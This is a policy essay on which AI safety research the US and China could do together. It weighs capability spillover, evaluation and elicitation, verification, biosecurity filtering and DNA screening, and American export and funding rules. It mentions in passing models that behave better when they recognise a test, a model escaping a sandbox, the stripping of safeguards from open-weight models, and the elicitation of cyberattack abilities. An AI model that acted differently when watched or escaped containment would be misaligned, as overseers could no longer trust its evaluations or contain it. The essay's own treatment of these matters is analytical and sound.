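Chinese AI researchers have more to teach their American counterparts, and less to learn from them, than Chinese nuclear scientists did when nuclear cooperation between the two countries began. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, recalls that the United States was then "pre-eminent in all" of the fields involved and China was a latecomer eager to learn (Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). Control over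 safeguards also differs. Governments own nuclear warheads and decide whether to fit them with locks, whereas companies train AI models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

Some of these differences favour joint research. If neither country has a reliable way to control advanced AI, their scientists can look for one together without the United States having to give anything away, and a near-peer is a more useful colleague in that search than a beginner. The difficulty is separating safety methods from the AI capabilities they are meant to control.

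### Alignment research and capability spillover

Bucknall and colleagues did not treat alignment as a separate area, perhaps because it overlaps with ordinary AI development more than testing does. This overlap produces capability spillover, in which safety research makes AI systems more capable as a side effect.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer shows people pairs of answers from a model and asks which they prefer. It uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The same procedure teaches the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions when people prefer refusals, and to program better when they prefer code that runs over code that crashes.

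The procedure also works for whatever preferences the developer chooses. RAND points out that a developer could use it to train a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

This example shows how spillover works, but it is a poor reason to refuse joint research now, because Chinese researchers have understood the technique for years. Yang Yaodong of Peking University helped write *Safe RLHF*, the 2023 paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite when they discuss the spillover. The real concern is that a joint project might produce the next technique of this kind, or reveal one that a Western laboratory has not published.

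RAND describes a less direct way that shared safety research could help Chinese developers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and its main purpose is to check whether a model is safe. In a few cases, its discoveries have also inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to a Chinese developer that cannot buy enough advanced chips. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would probably find most of these insights eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster.

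Researchers can measure at least some of the spillover. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends testing whether a safety method also raises scores that track general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. It gives the example of anomaly detection (flagging inputs or behaviour that look unusual), which researchers could improve without making the underlying model substantially more capable.

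Some tests of "safety" mostly measure ability, so a joint project cannot choose its topic by name alone. If the models that do best on general tests also do best on a safety test, a project that raises the safety score may just have made a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (2024) urges researchers to report this correlation for every new safety test and to design tests for which it is low. A joint project could adopt the same rule at the start. Two teams might also agree to publish a method only if it improved safety far more than performance, as in Sheehan's example of a technique that makes models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Safety and capability have no common unit, though, so the teams would have to agree on how to measure and compare the gains.

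By this measure, reward hacking would be one of the harder alignment topics to share. DeepSeek's engineers might be drawn to a joint project on it because the work could improve their products, and an American official might object for the same reason.

Work on monitoring seems safer to share. A monitor watches an agent's actions or reads its written reasoning and raises an alarm, and improving the monitor does not by itself make the agent more capable. Bucknall and colleagues likewise thought that rivals could evaluate systems for controlling and supervising AI without the risks of evaluating the models directly. Monitoring should interest Chinese developers too, since their regulators want them to detect and block improper behaviour by agents.

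Removing dangerous knowledge from a model should also have little spillover, because the aim is to make the model worse at something. The Singapore Consensus calls for methods that still work after someone retrains an open-weight model, which would suit Chinese developers who want to keep publishing their weights. This work has less commercial appeal than work on reward hacking, because customers will pay for an agent that does its job, but few will pay extra to have a capability removed that they never wanted.

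Even a method without any spillover could cause problems. RAND worries that more controllable AI would encourage China to use it in military systems before it was reliable enough. American officials had a similar fear about nuclear locks, and withheld the technology from Pakistan partly because they thought a country more confident of its control might keep its weapons closer to launch. This objection is rather broad, since it would also count against Chinese scientists making their own AI safer. It is strongest for military uses, and a joint project on chatbots or coding agents could stay some distance from those.

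Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* disagrees with RAND about American interests. It argues that experts in the two countries already share a very general understanding of alignment and control, and that the United States would gain from developing more precise shared practices with China, because an attack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the whole world economy. The disagreement with RAND is largely about how precise the shared material should be. General principles are safe to share but add little to what Chinese scientists know, while detailed methods are more useful and more likely to contain something a competitor wants.

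### Two evaluation projects compared

Two hypothetical projects in evaluation science illustrate the trade-off. In one, a Chinese team and a British team study whether existing tests are reliable. In the other, the same teams look for the best way to get a model to carry out cyberattacks, so that developers can find out how dangerous the model is.

The *reliability project* would use a published test and an open-weight model that both teams can download. The teams would first check for contamination, meaning test questions that were already in the model's training data. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 published questions correctly, but only 62 after the teams rewrite them at the same level of difficulty. Much of the 18-point gap is probably due to the model having memorized published questions.

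The two teams would then run the test separately to check whether it is repeatable. One might record a score of 55 and the other 67 because one allowed the model more time or gave it different tools. Finally, they would compare results across languages. A model might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 82 when a translator puts the same requests into Chinese. This comparison needs native speakers of both languages who also understand AI, and Bucknall and colleagues single out multilingual testing as work that especially benefits from global cooperation.

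The *elicitation project* would build a simulated company network and test whether a model can break into it. Suppose the model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts when given a simple instruction. The teams then write better prompts, connect the model to hacking tools, let it retry failed steps and give it extra training, until it succeeds in 60 of 100. The developer has learned that its model is far more dangerous than the first test suggested.

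The teams have also learned how to turn a weak attacker into a strong one. For some tests, a partner could share the question and withhold the answer, but here the method is the main finding, so the teams cannot report it without giving it away. Elicitation techniques also tend to be useful outside testing. Bucknall and colleagues recall that researchers once greatly improved models' answers on many tasks by telling them to "think step by step", and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. RAND adds that a developer could use a test of cyberattack abilities to train those abilities into a model.

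The table rates these two projects on the risks described by Bucknall and colleagues, who did not rate the projects themselves. It adds a "high" rating, which they did not need for the broader areas they assessed.

| | Reliability of tests | Eliciting cyberattack abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities generally | Minimal | Moderate |
| Advances the rival | Minimal | High if one team is well ahead |
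| Exposes sensitive information | Minimal | High |
| Opening for sabotage | Minimal | Moderate |
| Value to a Chinese university scientist | High | Moderate |
| Value to a Chinese developer | Moderate | High |

The elicitation project is more valuable to a developer than the reliability project, but it is also more dangerous to share. A company about to release a model wants to know the worst that the model can do, and an experienced elicitation team could find out. A university scientist may prefer the reliability project because it would produce papers that anyone can publish and cite, whereas much of the elicitation work would have to stay secret and so would do little for an academic career.

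The trade-off is strongest when the project transfers knowledge from one partner to the other. The more a Western team knows that a Chinese team does not, the more the Chinese team gains and the more the Western government has to lose. If the two teams are equally skilled, neither has much to teach or leak. Shanghai AI Laboratory independently produced findings on extreme risks that resembled Anthropic's, which suggests that the gap is small in some areas. Sheehan thinks the United States may currently lead in developing tests for such risks but could easily lose that lead.

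Partners give away less when they research a question that neither can yet answer. As far as anyone can tell, no laboratory has secretly solved the problem of models that recognise tests and behave better during them. A Chinese team could gain a great deal from helping to solve it without taking anything from its partner. A solution would also make tests for dangerous abilities more trustworthy, so the project could help with the most serious risks without the teams exchanging attack techniques.

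The boundary between the two projects is less firm than the table suggests. A team that records how scores change with different tools and settings will soon notice which settings produce the best performance, which is the beginning of elicitation. The teams could reduce this problem by choosing the settings in advance and measuring how much the scores vary, without searching for the highest score.

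Working only on harmless tasks reduces the risk of helping a rival but doesn't remove it. If the teams studied elicitation with chess problems, they would reveal nothing about cyberattacks, but a technique that made a model much better at chess might also work on other problems. Bucknall and colleagues thought that cooperating on tests of non-sensitive abilities might avoid helping a rival. That seems right for work on repeatability but doubtful for powerful elicitation techniques.

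A tester could also run secret questions on a developer's model inside a sealed computing environment. Early trials suggest that this can keep the questions private. The developer would receive a score without seeing the attack methods, so it might not learn enough to fix any problem the test found.

Sheehan disagrees with the more cautious view. In July 2026 he wrote that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as designing novel pathogens or evading human control, could be among the most valuable results of US-China engagement. He called the discussions "delicate but doable". If direct technical exchange proved too risky, the two sides could discuss their broader approaches instead. That would reduce the danger, but it would also be less useful to Chinese laboratories that already run their own tests.

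### Verification research

Verification can avoid much of this trade-off. The scientists who met in Venice saw that a checking method is easier to trust if both sides helped build it, a benefit that reading the published design can't provide.

Much research remains to be done on how to verify agreements about AI, and it doesn't require building better models. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, each would want proof that the other's developers had kept to the limit, without either side having to reveal its models. Researchers have proposed hardware that would record how much computation the chips performed, but the work is at an early stage and the record would have to survive physical tampering. Inspectors might still need to make spot checks on shipments of chips.

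Another line of research concerns *verifiable audits*, which would let an outsider confirm that a developer's reported safety test result is accurate and came from the model the developer says it tested. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove this without revealing the model's weights. Researchers also want to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues consider current methods badly inadequate for language models.

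One proposal for limiting the risk of hidden flaws is to develop the tools in the open and reward anyone who finds a weakness. Chinese researchers could then follow the work without joining it, but they could not be as sure of a design they had not helped choose or attack.

Verification is limited as an inducement because few people need it yet. A developer can use a better test before its next release, but a method for checking compliance with a treaty is of little use until governments want a treaty. State-backed laboratories and university groups are therefore more likely to be interested than DeepSeek or Zhipu. Verifiable audits might be an exception, since they could help a company convince foreign customers that its safety results are genuine.

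### From shared tests to an international standard

Several proposals would make this research usable by governments and companies. They differ in how much joint work they would require from scientists.

A common vocabulary for incidents is the easiest thing for rivals to share. RAND prefers such subjects to technical cooperation, and thinks Americans could learn from China, where all three of the AI regulations in force by January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. Sun Chenghao of CISS says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that a protocol for classifying incidents and agreed contact points would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis. Sun thinks the two countries must recognise shared vulnerabilities to do this, but don't need to trust each other first.

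Developers will need to do some technical work to agree on definitions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Baidu, MiniMax and several Western institutions, defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, damage to infrastructure or loss of property. A model that escaped a sandbox and was caught before it did any harm might not qualify, yet this is the kind of warning another developer would most want. The report does cover near misses elsewhere. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

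*Shared test suites* would involve more joint research. Graylin and colleagues describe a session in Shanghai where participants argued that countries could keep their own rules and build connections between them, as private international law does for cross-border contracts. Shared tests would be one such connection. The participants cited as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining enemies.

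Test designers would have to deal with secrecy from the start. If they publish the questions, developers can train on them and the results become meaningless. If each country keeps its questions from the other, the suite isn't shared. The designers could publish the method and some sample questions, then have a joint team write new ones for each round. This would give researchers from both countries a reason to keep working together, and they could use the reliability project to learn how often to replace the questions.

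With *mutual recognition*, a regulator or customer in one country would accept a test result from another. A developer could test its model in Shanghai and sell it abroad without repeating every test. For commercial developers, this may be the most attractive benefit of evaluation research. A column in China Daily in November 2025 warned that a major AI failure could lead other countries to impose duplicate testing requirements that would slow both American and Chinese companies. It called for joint work on detecting risks, evaluating models and responding to incidents, without shared laws.

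However, each side would need to know that the other's laboratory used the same settings, tested the model that the company sells and reported the result honestly. Scientists could show that two laboratories get the same result, but they could not make a regulator accept it, so each side would also need someone with the authority to do so. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), neither government has an institutional structure that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security.

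The most ambitious proposal is the evaluation standard that Graylin's contacts favoured, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the United Nations. The agency sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's ability to deceive its supervisors, so an AI version would need much better evaluation science to determine whether a model had passed.

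Its supporters would also have to decide which dangers to cover first. Graylin thinks that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain much support from Chinese regulators, and that work to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. Tests of whether a model could help with such attacks are among the most sensitive to share, so a standard could begin with how laboratories document their methods, repeat their tests and check for contaminated data, and leave each country to run the dangerous tests itself. Graylin does not report anyone in Shanghai asking for foreign inspectors.

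## Joint work on biosecurity safeguards

Experts in the United States and China often name biological terrorism as the AI risk on which the two countries could most easily work together, because a pathogen released in one country could soon reach the other and neither government wants a terrorist group to have one.

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) found a fair amount of agreement in unofficial talks in Beijing in November 2025, which included participants from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations in both countries. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* calls for joint international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AI, and for laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. It also says that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built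 from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the spread of open-weight models with biological abilities gives both countries an interest in cooperating.

All of this agreement concerns "non-state actors", so each government can condemn terrorists without discussing what the other's military laboratories might be doing. Scientists running a joint experiment can't separate terrorism from state weapons work so easily, because knowledge that helps a partner stop a terrorist may also help a weapons programme. Biology may therefore be one of the hardest subjects for the two countries' scientists to study together, even though their governments can agree on this risk more easily than on most others.

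### What the London signatories asked for

The London IDAIS statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full, lists biological priorities in detail. The signatories wrote that in two years the leading models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting. By mid-2025, models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

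The table sorts the signatories' six priorities by how much room each leaves for joint research. The signatories did not propose the projects in the last column.

| Priority | What the signatories wanted | Possible joint research |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in general | Developers combine several safeguards; governments fund research and help companies share good practice | Telling legitimate biology questions from malicious ones |
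| Closed models | Developers strengthen refusals, check users' identities and monitor use | Little, since each developer protects its own service |
| Open-weight models | Developers filter dangerous knowledge out of training data; researchers improve the methods and publish tools | Filtering, and safeguards that survive retraining |
| Testing | Leading AI countries build domestic capacity to measure how much models help with misuse | Test design, without the dangerous questions |
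| DNA orders | Governments coordinate on comprehensive, mandatory screening | Better screening software |
| Defence | Governments invest in detecting, containing and responding to attacks | Disease surveillance, air filtration and protective equipment |

Testing is the priority that governments are least likely to share. The early access that the signatories wanted for national authorities would come under a tiered system like laboratory biosafety levels, and neither government is likely to share that access with the other's scientists.

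Defensive work seems more open to foreigners. The signatories wanted particular attention given to regions where weak biosecurity puts everyone at risk. Asia CHS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) identifies opportunities for joint training and laboratory collaboration between China and Southeast Asian countries. A Western institute might join such a project, though much of the work would have little to do with AI.

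### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Most safeguards train a language model to refuse dangerous requests but don't remove its dangerous knowledge. If the model is open-weight, a user can download it and train the refusals away. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge in the first place.

A developer usually begins with a quick search for documents likely to contain dangerous material. A program called a classifier then examines those documents more closely to identify which to remove. The developer trains the model on the remaining documents, then tests whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge and still answers ordinary biology questions well.

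Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. Suppose a collection holds one million documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the others would miss 50 dangerous documents and delete 9,990 harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents it deletes would probably be about biology or medicine, because those are the easiest to mistake for dangerous ones. Losing too many of them may make a developer's model less useful to doctors.

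The published results are encouraging but limited. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them on text related to biological threats. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Also in 2025, Anthropic used filtering in a separate experiment to cut a model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third.

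However, the models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when they were given it, for example through a search tool. That is a serious weakness now that many models work as agents and look up information themselves. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the filtered information from the science that remained. The London signatories thought that filtering could slow the spread of dangerous abilities but would not be a lasting solution by itself, and they wanted researchers to test it at the scale of commercial models.

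Chinese developers have reason to want better filters because they release so many open-weight models. Tencent took a similar approach to cybersecurity when it trained Hy4. Chinese regulators also have reason to want better filters. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open-source models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy at once.

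Chinese scientists also have existing work to build on. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* #23 lists recent Chinese papers on safer protein models, defences against malicious retraining, and "unlearning", which removes harmful knowledge from a model after training. Work on protein models matters because developers train them partly or wholly on biological data, so a filter built for web pages may not work on them.

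Researchers from two countries would have to be careful about what they exchange, because a terrorist could use a list of the documents that a filter should remove as a reading list. They could avoid this problem by practising on a harmless subject. For example, they could remove everything about beekeeping from a small model's training data, then measure how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge. Each country could later apply the best method to dangerous material on its own. A Chinese team could also check whether a filter that works in English misses the same material in Chinese.

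### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a design from an AI model still has to make it. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a specialist company. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with known sequences of concern. If there is a match, a specialist can check who the customer is and why they want the material. Many matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers need to study dangerous pathogens.

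Screening works much better when many countries do it, since a customer turned away by one supplier can try another abroad. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) therefore covers DNA manufacturers, their customers, and sellers of desktop machines for making DNA. INHR developed the recommendations through an unofficial dialogue, mainly about military AI, among American, Chinese and other experts.

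Chinese AI researchers already work on this problem. *China Science Daily* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University tested 11 commercial models against a free international screening tool and found that AI could help users get around it. They called for stronger screening, methods that protect customers' privacy, and more sharing of information.

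That study suggests a joint project that would be useful but risky. Researchers could work together to reduce false alarms, or to let suppliers check orders without exposing a customer's commercial secrets. Studying how people evade screening is more sensitive because attackers could learn from the results what works. The two teams would have to agree beforehand to report weaknesses privately to whoever maintains the software, and to delay or limit publication.

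Governments decide whether to make screening mandatory. CACDA and NTI want each country's rules to fit its own laws, so scientists could help the two countries use compatible methods without either government accepting the other's regulations.

### How much interest China has shown

The best precedent for joint work with China in this field is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of ten principles for preventing the misuse of biological research. They grew out of Chinese efforts to promote a code of conduct for scientists under the Biological Weapons Convention. Tianjin University's biosafety centre developed the final text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, and the Partnership endorsed it in 2021. The principles cover matters such as training, research management, and care in publishing results.

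Writing the guidelines required sharing far fewer secrets than testing AI models would. But the Chinese scientists helped start the process, and the result was named after their university's city, which probably made the guidelines easier to promote in China. INHR cites them as a precedent for preventing misuse without blocking useful research.

The same Tianjin centre has since turned to AI. It endorsed INHR's recommendations along with three other Chinese organisations, including Concordia AI and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. INHR recommends that governments consider when they should restrict open-source models with dangerous biological abilities. The Chinese endorsements are notable because so many of China's developers depend on open release.

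Some Chinese scientists have also signed a more general warning that AI could help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature, possibly within a few years. The signatories called for work on technical safeguards. The July version of the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) lists Andrew Yao, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and Zhang Weiwen of the Tianjin centre. NTI's later list of signatories also includes Zeng Yi.

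Yao, Zeng and Tse were already well-known advocates of AI safety, so their signatures add little evidence of wider demand. Zhang's signature is more informative because his centre works on biosafety. The later list has 43 names, including one employee each from Anthropic and the American DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, but nobody from a Chinese AI developer or DNA supplier. Chinese developers and suppliers would have to use the safeguards, and their interest is much harder to establish.

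There is some interest in this area at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its researcher Xu Jia joined a Tsinghua CISS podcast where the speakers discussed how to measure how much a model actually helps its users, beyond checking whether it refuses a question. They also discussed where to put safeguards, from the model to the DNA supplier and the laboratory. A Western evaluation institute would ask the same questions.

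Chinese officials have also addressed the subject, though usually in passing. The second version of the government's framework, from September 2025, went furthest. It warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about biological and other weapons, and recommended excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The London signatories later recommended the same measure for open-weight models. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards faster than the United States would.

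On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, listed five kinds of AI risk. Wang mentioned biology within the fourth, between harmful online content and lost jobs, saying that AI was making it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang did not mention terrorism or weapons. Nine days later, *AI Safety in China* put the regulator's concern about AI and biology in a headline, giving the subject more prominence than Wang had.

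The fifth risk on Wang's list was technological "hegemony". Wang complained that certain countries fabricate test reports to discredit foreign AI models. This complaint makes it harder for a Western institute to publish alarming results on its own from a biological test of a Chinese model, and gives the institute a reason to let Chinese scientists help design the test.

Two weeks later a journalist asked China's foreign ministry how it judged the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. In the reply published by Yicai (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, talked about preventing misuse and keeping AI under control, pointed to the new version of the framework, and supported a leading role for the United Nations. He did not mention biology. His answer may reflect diplomatic habit more than indifference, but it gives little reason to expect Beijing to propose a bilateral project.

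China's detailed rules also give frontier risks limited attention. *AI Safety in China* #21 reported that the first national standards on AI security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks. Later guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. A Chinese developer could therefore meet most of its legal duties without knowing much about its model's biological capabilities, and would have little regulatory reason to assign engineers to a joint project on them.

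### Obstacles particular to biology

Researchers can measure whether a model makes biological misuse easier by giving the same tasks to two groups of non-experts, one with the model and one with only the internet. If 35 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, an increase researchers call *uplift*. As in other tests for dangerous abilities, realistic tasks and their answers can themselves be hazardous.

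INHR proposes using safe substitutes and not confirming a danger in the laboratory if doing so would create something dangerous. Two countries could agree on how to recruit participants, score their work and calculate uplift, while each writes its own sensitive tasks. Their results would be somewhat less comparable, because one country's tasks might be harder. They could estimate the difference by giving both groups of participants the same harmless laboratory tasks.

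The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 complicates even harmless projects. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming the pandemic on a laboratory leak in Wuhan. Later that month the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus may have appeared in the United States first. An American official who approves biological research with a Chinese laboratory now risks being accused of repeating a mistake that caused a pandemic. Chinese scientists have reason to worry that a foreign partner will ask for data that the Chinese government considers politically dangerous.

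The dispute has affected American funding. An executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, ended federal funding in China and other countries of concern for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, and for other life-science research that could reasonably threaten public health or national security. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

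A project on filtering text involves no pathogens and seems well outside the first ban. The second is broader, and a cautious university lawyer might worry about any project that tests whether AI can help design a virus. The order restricts federal money, so a British institute or a private foundation could pay for work that an American agency would not. An American university taking part would still have to consider the risk to its other grants.

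American restrictions on biological data are a separate problem. Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases, which hold sensitive information such as people's genetic data. A joint team could not rely on those databases to build or test a biological AI model.

China restricts its own data as well. Its regulation on human genetic resources, in force since 2019 and amended in 2024, forbids foreign organisations from collecting Chinese people's genetic material in China or sending it abroad. They can use it in research with a Chinese partner, but they usually need official approval. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, also reserves higher-risk biotechnology research for organisations established in China. These rules would heavily restrict a project that trained a model on patients' genomes but would hardly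 affect one that filtered web pages. Partners should still check the current text of both countries' rules before they start, because officials can change what counts as sensitive before a project is finished.

*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), which followed a conference of more than 100 experts in California, offers some common ground on secrecy. It calls for international collaboration in line with the Biological Weapons Convention, but also for protecting biological information that could help malicious actors. A joint project would have to turn these general principles into a specific list of what each team may see and publish.

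### Projects that look both wanted and permitted

Filtering training data for open-weight models is the most promising joint project. China's 2025 framework recommended it, it suits the way Chinese developers release their models, and researchers can develop the methods on harmless subjects without handling pathogens or genetic data. Commercial developers are unlikely to show foreigners their training data, so a university or Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably have to train the test models. A Western partner could help by providing computing time for the training, if export rules allowed it.

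DNA screening is nearly as good a subject for joint work. Chinese scientists have studied its weaknesses, and Chinese and American organisations both want stronger rules. The safest work to share is on false alarms, privacy and compatible software, using public information. Tests of how to evade screening need much tighter control, and either government might reasonably refuse to let its scientists take part in them.

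The two countries could also develop a common method for measuring uplift while keeping separate sets of dangerous test tasks. Scientists would probably value this more than regulators currently do. A new code of conduct for AI in biology, modeled on the Tianjin guidelines, would be even easier to develop, but Chinese researchers would gain little new technical knowledge from it.

Joint laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, shared collections of hazardous test questions, and projects that depend on Chinese patients' genetic data look like poor choices. Some Chinese scientists might want them, but they carry high security risks and face the greatest legal obstacles.

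## American security objections and the rules that follow from them

Many American politicians think their universities already share too much with China. They can object to joint safety research without believing that Chinese safety researchers are spies, because a scientist could join a project in good faith, learn something useful in an American laboratory and take it home to an institute that also works for the military.

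### The case against joint research

The most worrying transfer is of skill, including the unpublished methods that attract Chinese scientists to joint research. Sharing these skills matters more when the gap between the two countries is small. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* (2026) put the American lead in the most advanced models at months rather than years, so a Chinese laboratory might not need to learn much to catch up. RAND, which supports limited engagement, worries about capability spillover for the same reason.

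John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, objects on military grounds. "Americans' tax dollars should never subsidize China's military ambitions," he said (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). His committee's 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse* counted more than 1,400 papers in two years from Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners, and linked more than half of them to China's defence sector. All of those papers were public, so the count is weak evidence that the Chinese military gained more from the work than it could have learned by reading them. But a professor often can't tell who else a partner works for. In AI safety, several of the natural partners are state bodies, and one member of CnAISDA has an arm that serves the military industry.

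Joint work could also lend credibility to a government that uses "safety" to mean censorship. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term". He was referring mainly to infrastructure such as 5G networks, but the objection also applies to research. Because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, covers political content as well as models that escape human control, a joint benchmark bearing an American university's name might reward a model for refusing to discuss the Tiananmen massacre.

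The last objection is that Beijing could let a research project begin and then refuse to continue it without concessions on chips and delisting, which rank high among China's requests. Singer and Sheehan both reject such a trade.

These objections apply more to some projects than to others. The worry about skill is serious for elicitation but weak for a study of whether existing tests are repeatable. The bargaining objection mostly concerns governments, since a university can't offer concessions on export controls. The military objection is the hardest for a university to answer, because it would have to prove that the work won't later be put to military use in a laboratory it can't inspect.

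### The weapons-laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American scientists have worked with Chinese colleagues on nuclear security, a more dangerous subject than AI evaluation. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The scientists worked only on ways to verify arms control agreements and to guard and account for nuclear material. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated a protection system at an institute in Beijing. The Commerce Department had put the academy on the Entity List in 1997, so a listing did not by itself end the work.

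An espionage scandal ended the exchanges in 1999. American officials suspected that China had stolen the design of the W88, a modern submarine-launched warhead, and in March Los Alamos fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. In May a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secrets but never with passing them to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge apologised to him.

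American intelligence agencies reviewed the damage that spring. They concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had also learned from contact with foreign scientists, conferences, publications and its own research. They could not say how much each had contributed. Today's critics have a fair point, since ordinary scientific contact was one of these sources. But the public record does not show that a warhead secret leaked through the exchange programme itself.

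The episode is also discouraging for a Chinese scientist now weighing an American offer. The exchanges ended over a suspected theft unrelated to their subject, and good conduct within the programme could not prevent that.

### Export controls

An American researcher who wants a Chinese partner usually starts with the university's compliance office. Bucknall and colleagues describe the normal checks: whether someone could misuse the results, whether the partner has military links, and whether the partner or the technology appears on a government list.

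The best known of these rules is the Entity List. Americans need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the Commerce Department usually refuses. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March, saying they helped to modernise China's military. Both would otherwise be among the more plausible partners for safety research. SenseTime and iFlytek, two older AI companies, have been on the list since 2019.

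In September 2025 the Commerce Department made the Entity List harder to use by extending its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. According to the trade scholar Cui Fan's analysis in Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, this raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. The United States suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce, so anyone planning a project now has to check whether it is back in force. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) also shows a further revision of the Entity List among the Commerce Department's planned rules.

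A listing restricts what Americans may send to an organisation, but it does not forbid them to talk to the organisation or write a paper with its staff. Many institutions limit contact more than the law requires. Shortly after Huawei was listed in 2019, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days when the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

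When a researcher in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese visitor, US law treats the conversation as an export to China, even if the knowledge never leaves the country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*.

Most university science escapes these rules through the exemption for *fundamental research*, which means research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and share widely, and on which they have not accepted publication limits for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption applies to the information that the research produces. It does not cover equipment or controlled technology brought in from outside the project.

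### Federal money

Export law leaves a good deal of room for open research. Funding rules leave less, and they are changing faster.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list, the Section 1286 list, of foreign institutions it considers a risk to American research. In July 2026 it added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*). The list then had 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. The department gave no evidence against individual institutions. Researchers with Pentagon funding may not collaborate with any of them or use their equipment. An American researcher on a Pentagon grant therefore may not work with Pan Xudong, the Fudan scientist who contributed to the Singapore agenda.

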